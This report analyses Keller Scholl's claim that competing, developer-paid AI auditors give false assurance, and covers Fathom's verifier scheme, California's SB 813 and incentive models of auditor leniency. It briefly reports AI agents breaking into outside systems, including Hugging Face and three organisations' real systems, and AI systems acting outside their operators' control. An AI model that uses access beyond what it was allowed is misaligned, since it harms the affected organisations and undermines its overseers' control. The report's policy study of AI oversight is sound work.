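# Keller Scholl's argument that independent AI audits give a false sense of safety

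## What Scholl argued, and whom he was answering

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. In July 2026 Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argued in the online publication Transformer that a marketplace of AI auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety, so its audits would reassure people without protecting them. He was answering Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, who wants governments to license private organisations that compete to verify AI systems. This report is based on the thesis of Scholl's essay, not its full text, and attributes only that thesis to him. The supporting arguments and objections come from other writers, who are named with them.

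Governments have begun to call for private audits. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require them for the largest developers, and in December a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Fathom's case for a market

Fathom has spent two years developing a scheme built on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses to check whether an AI developer or system meets set safety outcomes. A few weeks before Scholl wrote, Fathom argued in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to grade their own work. Under its scheme, government would set the outcomes, competing IVOs would check whether they are met, and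 developers that pass would gain a trusted signal and a clearer legal position.

According to Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, most people working on IVOs in the United States assume that a government agency would be too bureaucratic to evaluate such fast-moving technology in time, and that politics would interfere with its staffing and funding. Speed is therefore one reason for wanting private auditors, and it is also one of the two things that Scholl expects to crowd out safety.

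The other part of the answer is that a market might build a profession. Freedman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made this case in Fortune (2026) on 8 August, too late to be the text Scholl answered. They were defending the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers, and they valued it above all for creating a market in oversight. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is now inside the companies that build it. They argued that paying customers for verification would draw engineers, cybersecurity researchers and eventually insurers into a field outside those companies. Freedman therefore sees the market, which Scholl treats as the scheme's defect, as a large part of the scheme's purpose.

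Fathom's position on competition is less settled than that suggests. In its June statement, Fathom listed the choice between a single IVO and a competitive marketplace as an open question. It held that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It said a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one". Yet on 23 July Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act in a press release that described the bill as building a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers" for frontier models, that is, for the catastrophic tier. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Scholl's objection applies strongly to the July statement but less to the June one, where Fathom had already partly conceded that competition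 among auditors suits some risks badly.

Fathom faulted a proposal from OpenAI under which developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licence required and no rules to protect the auditors' financial independence. It approved of the safeguards in Anthropic's policy framework against auditor shopping, which means choosing the auditor most likely to give a quick, cheap or favourable result. Both sides see a danger in letting developers choose freely, but they disagree about whether a licence and conflict-of-interest rules can hold competing auditors to a standard. Scholl's "always", if meant literally, implies that these measures cannot do so.

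Other critics of the scheme object to a conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting a developer pick its own safety auditor creates one, and proposes replacing the auditor with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would be risking its own capital on the assessment. This objection would hold even if there were only one auditor, so long as the developer paid it and could dismiss it, whereas an argument about the market depends on auditors competing for the developer's business. The two problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the other. For example, a rule that forbids auditors to own shares in their clients would not stop a rival from offering to finish in half the time.

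The essay appeared in Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of advanced AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes it, that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and that funders have no say in what it publishes. Transformer runs an opinion section for outside authors, so the argument is Scholl's and not the publication's editorial position. Its newsroom has since reported opinion moving in the other direction. In November, Irwin described a growing consensus among safety-minded lawmakers and policy researchers that AI oversight will need continuing monitoring by third parties tied to neither industry nor government.

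### Audits, evaluations and who performs them

People in this debate use "audit" loosely, which causes some of the disagreement. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a series of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and count how many it completes. The score also depends on the tools, memory and budget that the tester gives the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness" and stresses in guidance that Fathom summarises. A capable model can look harmless if its harness is poor.

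An auditor may use such scores, but also wants to know whether the developer ran suitable tests, whether its safeguards exist and work, whether its security is adequate, and whether it kept its promises. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI systems, distinguishes several kinds of audit. These include deployment audits, which examine what follows from giving certain people certain access to a system; security audits; and governance audits, which examine the institutions that build and regulate AI. Audits also vary in breadth. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a range from broad reviews, where the assessor has only a general idea of what to look for, to specific assessments with a nearly true-or-false result, such as whether the system exceeded a given number or whether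 the company kept a given commitment.

If a company passes one kind of audit, the public learns almost nothing about whether it would pass another. The Illinois law measures developers against their own promises, which Irwin calls a fairly light requirement, though stronger than anything before it. The FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. Fathom goes further and wants verifiers to examine the models with their own tools, as a laboratory crash-tests a car, which it says is not a "transparency audit". All of these count as audits in the broad sense used here, but a developer that has passed the Illinois kind has shown only that it follows its own plan, which may be a poor one.

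The companies in question are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. Each law sets its own thresholds for them. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission a third-party audit of their compliance and publish a summary, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets several tiers of duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

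For now, developers do much of the testing themselves and invite outsiders to do some more. The best-known outsider is METR, an independent research organisation. Irwin notes that companies bring it in voluntarily, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, examines whether such an arrangement, which the developer offers and defines, amounts to meaningful oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims about AI as resting "entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. "Entirely" is a little too strong, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests AI, but companies do usually pick the tester.

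There is no mature market of AI auditors yet on which to test Scholl's prediction, and the standards for audits are still being written. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs such standards, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. MINT Lab reports that AVERI's founding framework defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information the developer does not publish. Licensed verification of the kind Fathom proposes has barely begun. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other industries, and accountants or product inspectors may not be a good guide to people who test AI.

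### The summer of 2026

Scholl was writing in a busy month for AI oversight. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. On 17 July Bloomberg News reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had drawn from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. By early August Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had entered the real systems of three organisations after a setup error gave them live internet access. On 12 August Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to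 hold AI companies accountable* that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors and that a debate had begun over the idea.

### Three claims in one sentence

Scholl's thesis is short, but it contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The claim that competition lowers standards means that auditors who compete for developers' business will do less thorough work than they would without that competition. They should therefore be compared with auditors chosen and paid in another way, rather than with a perfect audit. The best evidence would come from places that changed how auditors win work and left everything else alone. Competition could also raise standards. If insurers, business customers or courts gave more weight to a strict auditor's verdict, developers would have a reason to pay for strictness. Fathom is counting on roughly this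 kind of incentive when it speaks of market advantage and access to insurance. The effect of competition depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell a strict audit from a lax one.

The supply of auditors also matters. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin, whose article describes a severe shortage of people with the skills IVOs would need. Auditors with too much work could turn away clients who wanted a rushed job, or they might rush every job. Either way, the early market may look little like the one in which many firms undercut each other.

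"Always" is a much bolder claim, and the easiest to refute, since one well-documented market in which rival auditors kept their standards up would be enough. That would still leave the more modest claim that competition lowers standards unless something specific prevents it, which would also be awkward for Fathom. A legislator would then need to know what the safeguard is, who enforces it, and whether it would survive years of lobbying by the companies that pay for the audits. Supporters of a licensed market can accept the modest claim and argue about the rules, but they can't accept "always" because it implies that no rules would help.

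False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the audit behind it justifies. It requires both a limited audit and an audience that reads too much into it. A superficial audit misleads nobody if everyone knows it is superficial, but even a careful audit can mislead many people if they take "passed" to mean "safe" when the auditor checked only that the company had followed its own plan.

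Competition among auditors is only one possible source of the problem. Apollo Research lists false confidence and "safety washing", the use of safety work for show, among the limitations of audits in general. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor with no rivals, or a government department, would be using the same inadequate methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A single state-appointed auditor could neglect those harms as easily as competing auditors could.

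Today the public mainly has developers' own accounts of their tests to go on, and even a hurried outside audit may catch something a developer missed or kept quiet about. An audit leaves people worse off than no audit only if its verdict replaces some other protection, such as a regulator's investigation, a customer's request for more tests, or a court's closer look at the developer's conduct.

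## How Fathom's market of licensed verifiers would work

Fathom's scheme is a kind of regulatory market, in which licensed private regulators compete for the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, proposed such markets for AI in 2019. The government would require developers to buy regulation from a licensed private body, and would regulate those bodies. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, which he called private governance. Developers could choose to be certified by a government-authorised private body, and would gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

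Fathom drew its design partly from history. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman recalls that railroad companies divided North America into time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government wrote the zones into law. He moved from this kind of private governance to regulatory markets, and then to tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Tort law exists in every state and covers physical injury and property damage, which were among Fathom's main near-term concerns. The result was the multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO), a private body that a state would license to audit and certify AI companies. By mid-2025 Fathom was calling these bodies IVOs.

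Freedman described a regulatory market as compulsory for developers, but the MRO scheme was optional. When verification is optional, a developer can choose none of the licensed bodies instead of having to pick one, so a strict verifier may lose a client without any rival gaining one.

### From outcomes to certificates

The most detailed version of the scheme is the March 2025 text of SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that text clause by clause and still uses the name MRO.

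**Setting outcomes.** Government decides which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and taxpayers bear the cost. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* gives biological risk, child safety and autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself) as examples. It compares the approach to limits on emissions or accident rates, where government sets the limit and others decide how to meet it. Few such numerical limits exist for AI. The 2025 bill required only "acceptable mitigation of risk", and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it gave no objective criteria for judging what was acceptable. With a standard this vague, verifiers would in practice decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice Hadfield and Freedman want government to make.

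**Licensing verifiers.** Under the 2025 bill, an applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers and handle specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The plan also had to state how long a certificate would last and which updates to a model would require a new one. The state attorney general would judge the applicant's plan, staff and independence from the AI industry, and would refuse a licence to any applicant that fell short, but could not modify the plan. The attorney general also had to license at least one body, and a coalition of consumer and children's groups warned that this could mean licensing an applicant even if none qualified. An amended version let the state recover its costs through fees on applicants and licensed bodies.

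**Writing the criteria.** Each verifier turns the outcomes into its own technical tests, so two verifiers could test for the same outcome in different ways. Comparing the methods could help verifiers learn which one works, but developers could also find out which is easier to pass. Under the proposal in Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*, verifiers would have to keep revising their standards and methods as the technology develops.

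A developer decides whether to apply for verification and which verifier to use. If it never applies, it loses only the benefits of being verified. Fathom's outline does not mention fees. The 2025 amendments called for verifiers to be transparent about their revenue from certification, which implies that they would sell it, and the final law expressly lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses. This is a client-pays model, in which the audited party chooses and pays its auditor.

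**Testing.** Hadfield and Freedman insist that IVOs, not developers, should design and run the tests. The 2025 bill also let outside security firms, hired by either the verifier or the developer, do some of the testing. A developer that failed would get no certificate, but the committee's summary lists no rule against its trying another verifier.

Fathom has rehearsed this step once. Its *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day-long role-playing exercise with the technical team at Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Specialists in fields from machine learning and cybersecurity to tort law and mental health acted out the verification process, then discussed a model that writes vulnerable code and another that produces material encouraging self-harm. Fathom's account gives no results, so it is evidence that people have tried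 to work out the procedure, but not that the procedure catches dangerous models. The exercise also could not have tested Scholl's prediction, because it involved no paying client or rival verifier.

**Monitoring.** The 2025 bill required each verifier to plan for oversight after certification, including how developers would disclose newly detected risks and incidents, how whistleblowers at certified developers would be protected, and how a developer would correct any later failure to comply. The verifier also had to report every year to the attorney general and the legislature. Much of this oversight relies on the developer telling the verifier what has gone wrong.

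**Withdrawing a certificate or a licence.** A verifier had to decertify any model that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the verifier's own licence, which otherwise expired after three years, on any of five grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it systematically failed to follow the plan;
- a material change had compromised its independence from the AI industry;
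- advances in technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The only penalty a verifier faced for misconduct, however serious, was losing its licence. The consumer and children's groups also objected that a developer could keep its legal protection while the attorney general was taking action against the verifier that had certified it.

### The case for sharing the work

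Hadfield and Freedman start from the premise that government has a technical deficit and industry has a democratic one. Government lacks the companies' speed and expertise, and companies that regulate themselves decide for everyone else which risks are worth taking. A market can supply expertise and a motive to invent better tests, but not public consent.

They therefore give government several jobs that no private body can do. It sets baselines that bind every developer, including those that would never volunteer. It decides who is liable when an AI system causes harm, which insurers need to know to price the risk. It also grants and withdraws the verifiers' licences, which they see as the difference between this scheme and self-regulation. They say self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by making developers seem accountable when they are not. Scholl makes a similar complaint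 about audits, so the two sides disagree largely about how much difference a licence makes.

Fathom also favours this system because technical experts would write the standards instead of legislators, and because states could begin at once and recognise each other's verifiers, much as they do driving licences. It expects the market advantage of being verified to direct attention to the greatest risks. Freedman wants regulators that can try a method, find that it fails and replace it, because nobody knows how frontier systems will develop.

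These are good reasons to doubt that a legislature could write lasting technical rules for AI, but weaker reasons to have verifiers compete, as the historical precedents show. Hadfield and Freedman cite FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under federal supervision, and ICANN, which manages internet names. Both face little competition, and a brokerage that finds FINRA too strict cannot switch to a more lenient rival. The railroads' time zones succeeded because everyone adopted the same ones. Fathom's example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies consumer products, is a closer precedent because product testers do compete for manufacturers' business. Most of the other precedents show that government can delegate regulation to a private body, which Scholl's thesis does not deny.

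Fathom's polling has a similar gap. Freedman reports that 65% of voters would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. But that coalition includes AI companies, while IVOs are supposed to be independent of them, and the question does not mention competition.

### Safeguards against a race to lower standards

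The worry about competition predates Scholl's essay. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that letting private companies certify AI safety could create a "race to the bottom". The scheme's supporters propose several protections.

The first safeguard against lenient verifiers is for government to set the required level of safety. Verifiers can then compete on price, speed and method, but not on how safe a system has to be. This works well where that level can be measured, but it would do little under a standard like "acceptable mitigation of risk", because a lenient verifier could claim that a system met it.

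A verifier that passes an unsafe model to please one client could lose its licence, and with it the right to serve any client, so a good reputation with the state should be worth more than a single fee. But the state would have to find out that the verifier had done this. The committee noted that the 2025 bill made no specific provision for monitoring verifiers beyond their own annual reports and internal audits, and doubted that the attorney general had the capacity to watch them continuously. The threat of losing a licence would also be weaker in a small market, and Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify. Revoking one licence would then remove a large part of the country's capacity to verify AI, so an official might well hesitate to do it.

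The original bill had each applicant audit its own independence, including its board and its sources of funding. The amendments of spring 2025 required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and to require reports on verifiers' directors, donors and certification revenue. The final law also forbids verifiers from accepting terms that make their fees depend on the result, although a verifier that refuses to certify a client can still lose next year's contract.

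As the bill's sponsor in 2025, Fathom was promoting rules for a market that it might enter, which raises a question about its own independence. The committee described it as hoping to become an MRO, and Fathom named itself as one of the few organisations likely to qualify. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. This conflict does not make Fathom's arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to settle the licensing criteria.

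Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments could accept verification by an IVO licensed anywhere in a trusted network. This would spare developers from repeating the same audit in every state. But verifiers could then seek their licence from the least demanding member of the network, so competition between licensing governments could bring back the problem that licensing was meant to solve.

### SB 813 on its way into law

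SB 813 was a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records until its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with Fathom's scheme in March 2025. Legislators rewrote it several times over the next 18 months (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), reducing the legal reward for verified developers.

| Version | Who licenses verifiers | What verification is worth in court |
|---|---|---|
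| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special benefit |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
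| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | The same as in July |

The first version was by far the most generous. The Senate committee called it near-total immunity and gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving fleet, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer unless they could prove intentional misconduct. The committee feared that companies would have a reason to avoid looking for problems, since knowing about a danger could only hurt them. Such a broad defence also fits poorly with Freedman's account that Fathom chose to work within existing law rather than propose a new liability regime.

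McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would start by assuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could bring evidence to the contrary. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, dated 1 May. By January 2026 the bill had dropped the presumption too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new commission would license IVOs, which would still certify and decertify AI models. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that this version lacked "clear incentives". The objection had some merit, because the bill no longer offered developers a legal reward for certification.

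The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and the Assembly changed it again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a plan for a seven-member commission to write two tiers of voluntary standards. The lower tier would cover compliance with state law, and the higher would reward systems that substantially exceeded it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI standards for every industry from health care to transport. The final text dropped the commission and the two tiers.

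SB 813 is law, although some accounts list it as having failed. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August 2026, and Fathom (2026) announced the bill's passage the next morning. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, according to the official history reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signing and gives 1 January as the date the law takes effect. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs.

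The enacted law is much narrower than Fathom's original scheme. It provides for licensing but does not set safety outcomes for AI systems. IVOs no longer have a duty to certify or decertify anything, and no developer has to hire one. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity and failure to follow standards. Obsolete methods and harm from a verified model were grounds for revocation in 2025 but are not on that list. The agency may be able to add them, and it must keep its criteria up to date.

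The legal benefit is modest too. An audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful safety standards, so the clause may add little. Hadfield and Freedman report that an Ohio bill would go further, giving developers that submit to verification the rebuttable presumption that California dropped.

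### California's plan to make verification compulsory

California may not keep its voluntary system for long. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that acted outside their operators' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and its companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets independence standards for them.

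The agencies' report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. Fathom (2026) said the report reflected many of its own recommendations, and Freedman called it a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" for catastrophic risk.

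In some respects the roadmap is closer to the regulatory market of 2019 than SB 813 is, because it restores compulsion and government-set standards. The auditing nonprofit AVERI welcomed that combination in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the report. AVERI also agreed that IVOs should make monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement their first priority. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would begin work with the legislature in January to put independent verification and the other main proposals into law.

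Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the section on IVOs but noted that it leaves open who would select and pay them. He found it encouraging that the report explicitly left those choices to the legislature. If legislators let developers do both, California will have a compulsory client-pays market for catastrophic risks. Fathom said in June that a competitive marketplace was a less natural fit for risks of that kind.

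## Why a developer may prefer the quicker, cheaper auditor

When developers pay for their own audits, the quality of those audits depends partly on what developers want to buy. Even an honest, careful developer may buy the weaker audit if it considers only the expenses and harms it would bear itself.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release and can hire either a strict verifier or a lenient one. The strict verifier charges more and takes longer, but it finds more faults, which the developer then fixes. A developer that looks only at its own finances will choose the strict verifier if:

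(fall in accident probability) × (loss the developer itself would bear) > (extra fee) + (extra days) × (cost of a day's delay)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strict verifier charges $4 million more and needs 50 more days, and that each day of delay costs the developer $2 million in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. Suppose also that the strict audit lowers the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. It costs an extra $104 million in all, so it is worth buying only if an accident would cost the developer more than $5.2 billion.

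Nearly all of that $104 million is the cost of delay, so the result depends much more on time than on fees:

| Change to the invented example | Loss above which the developer prefers the strict verifier |
|---|---|
| None | $5.2 billion |
| Both verifiers charge the same fee | $5 billion |
| The strict audit takes 10 extra days, not 50 | $1.2 billion |
| Both audits take equally long | $200 million |
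| The strict audit cuts the accident risk by 0.1 points, not two | $104 billion |

Subsidising the strict verifier's fee would achieve little here. Requiring the same review period for every audit would help much more, provided the lenient verifier could not meet the requirement by leaving the file untouched for 50 days.

A strict verifier is also more likely to refuse a certificate, a cost the example leaves out. If refusal were 10 percentage points more likely and delayed the release by another 100 days, the expected cost would rise by $20 million, and the developer would have to stand to lose more than $6.2 billion to prefer the strict verifier.

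The developer's calculation also ignores harm to other people. Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of damage, mostly to hospitals and power companies, and the developer would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost customers. The strict audit would then save the developer an expected $40 million, much less than the audit costs. Counting everyone's losses, it would save an expected $400 million, nearly four times its cost. The strict audit is therefore better for the public, but the developer would choose it only if it had to bear at least 26% of the damage.

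Delay can also hurt the public if people are waiting for a useful product. In this example, the strict audit would stop being worthwhile for society once a day's delay cost more than about $7.9 million. So a preference for speed is not always against the public interest, but the developer has no reason to find out whether it is.

### Shopping among honest verifiers

Auditor shopping can weaken a market even if every verifier is honest. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each verifier has an 80% chance of recognising an unsafe model. One verifier would wrongly pass the model 20% of the time. If the developer can try a second verifier after a refusal, and the two err independently, the chance of a pass rises to 36%. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers, and five attempts would raise the chance to 67%.

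Real verifiers would probably use similar tests and miss similar things, so these figures exaggerate the effect. Repeated audits also take time, and a developer losing $2 million a day might not wait for many of them. It would do better to ask around first and hire the verifier known for passing systems like its own, which would also leave no record of refusals.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents a mathematical model of shopping among credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the riskiness of bonds and similar investments. In the model, the seller of an investment sees each agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it, and only the ratings the seller buys become public. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust every rating they see.

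Investors, sellers and agencies were worse off in total with two agencies than with one, even when both agencies told the truth. The seller could buy the good rating, hide the bad one and overcharge trusting investors, so the second agency's extra information was wasted. Shopping for ratings did no harm if every investor understood how it worked.

The model's remedy starts with making sellers pay before they learn the rating, so that agencies gain nothing by inflating it. Sellers could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies disclose every rating that a seller requests. They also want a regulator to oversee agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work. California's ban on fees that depend on the result addresses the incentive to inflate ratings, but it does not by itself stop a developer from hiding a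 refusal.

The comparison with AI probably makes AI audits look better than they are. A sceptical investor can refuse to buy a bond, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never have dealt with the AI developer, so distrusting the certificate would not have helped it.

### The verifier's choice

A developer that wants a lenient audit still has to find someone willing to sell it one. For a verifier that cares only about profit, leniency pays if:

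(extra profit from leniency) > (chance of being caught) × (value of the licence)

Suppose an auditor would gain $10 million from leniency, by keeping the fees of a client that would otherwise leave and by saving staff time, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence reaches 20%. A state could reach that level by re-examining one in four audits, if it recognised a lenient one 80% of the time and always revoked the licence. If it revoked only half the time, the chance would fall to 10% and leniency would be profitable again.

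Competition affects both what an auditor can earn from a lenient audit and what it risks losing. Rivals push down profits, which makes a licence less valuable. If it were worth only $20 million, the state would have to catch half of all lenient audits to deter them. But rivals also push down the fee for a lenient audit. Bolton and colleagues found the same two effects in a model of rating agencies, which inflate a rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to their reputation. In a simple two-period version of the model, the effects cancelled out exactly, so competition didn't change whether agencies inflated ratings, though it still gave sellers more chances to shop around.

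Another weakness of a market with several verifiers is that developers need only one of them to be lenient. Suppose the chance of being caught is 25%. That deters a verifier whose licence is worth $50 million, but not one that plans to leave the business and values its licence at $30 million. Even if four verifiers are careful and only one is careless, most audits could be careless, because the clients who most want leniency would all go to the careless one.

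There are few frontier developers, so each is a valuable client. Bolton and colleagues found that a rating agency is more prone to inflate ratings for a seller that brings it large or repeated business. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) reviews the legal theory that auditors behave well because their reputation with many clients is worth more than anything they could gain by covering for one. She notes that critics have found several ways this can fail: nobody may be able to tell afterwards that the auditor was at fault, one client's fees may outweigh the auditor's reputation, or the auditor may be close to leaving the business.

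The people doing the work may also have different incentives from their employer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is evaluating, and who worries that if he criticises it, he will lose the offer and won't be invited to evaluate again. The case is hypothetical, but Bak-Coleman uses it to criticise real independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that the Forum's employment check overlooks pending job offers. Losing a $50 million licence would hurt the verifier's owners much more than an employee who had already left to join the client.

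### Paying auditors to be good

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government could make careful auditing profitable in a regulatory market for AI. They assumed that good auditing costs more than it earns, so the auditors in their model do cheap, useless work unless the government steps in. A flat subsidy does not help because good and bad auditors both collect it.

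An alternative, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, fails in the model. AI companies can see how good their auditor is, and they learn to behave safely when it is good. The good auditor then catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it stops investing in better tests, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. In their 2024 revision of *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues warn that such auditors would give only a "false impression of safety".

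They recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every auditor but take the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour it should have found. The payment has to be larger than the profit an auditor gives up by doing good work. In their main example, good work costs an auditor 1 unit of profit, the payment is 1.2 units, and a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies. Many auditors then choose to be good, and more companies behave safely. Making bounties a fifth of the total payment was enough to make the scheme fail.

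The vigilant payment serves the same purpose as the threat of losing a licence and has the same weakness, because both depend on the government finding out independently that an auditor has missed something. Bova and colleagues accept this, and say the scheme needs a government that understands the latest AI systems and monitors them itself. But lack of government expertise is one of the main reasons people give for wanting private auditors. A government may need less expertise to check a sample of audits than to do all of them, though it would still need a good deal.

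The study is only indirect evidence about Scholl's thesis, because it does not model auditors competing for clients. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 changed nothing, but cutting the number of AI companies to 10 made the payments less effective, which is a bad sign for an industry with few frontier developers. Bova and colleagues expected that if auditors competed, having few of them would reduce the amount of good auditing. This untested guess is the opposite of what Scholl's thesis would suggest. They also expected AI companies to pay more to auditors who would judge them favourably, which is closer to Scholl's view.

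The authors compared the auditors with a government regulator that was equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The regulator made companies safer because it never switched to cheap, useless work. The authors still favoured the market, because the regulator also slowed companies down where the risks were low enough for society to prefer speed. They add that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so their reasoning supports the market less for catastrophic risks.

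### Does leniency always win?

Lenient audits can take over only if developers want them and at least one verifier finds them profitable. Several things could change one or both of those conditions, so this outcome is not inevitable.

A binding, measurable minimum standard limits how lenient a verifier can be, as the scheme's supporters argue. But it covers only dangers that someone has written a test for, and verifiers could still save money by not looking for new ones.

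With the numbers above, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to make leniency unprofitable. The chance has to be high enough to deter the verifier with the least to lose.

A developer liable for 30% of the damage in the $20 billion example would voluntarily choose the strict verifier. Verifiers could be liable too. If a lenient verifier risked $150 million in damages as well as its $50 million licence, a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. But a small firm could not pay $150 million, and the threat of a very large fine could drive careful auditors out of the market along with careless ones. Langenbucher argues against strict liability for AI auditors, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, though some scholars favour it for auditors and rating agencies in finance. She would rely more on accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods.

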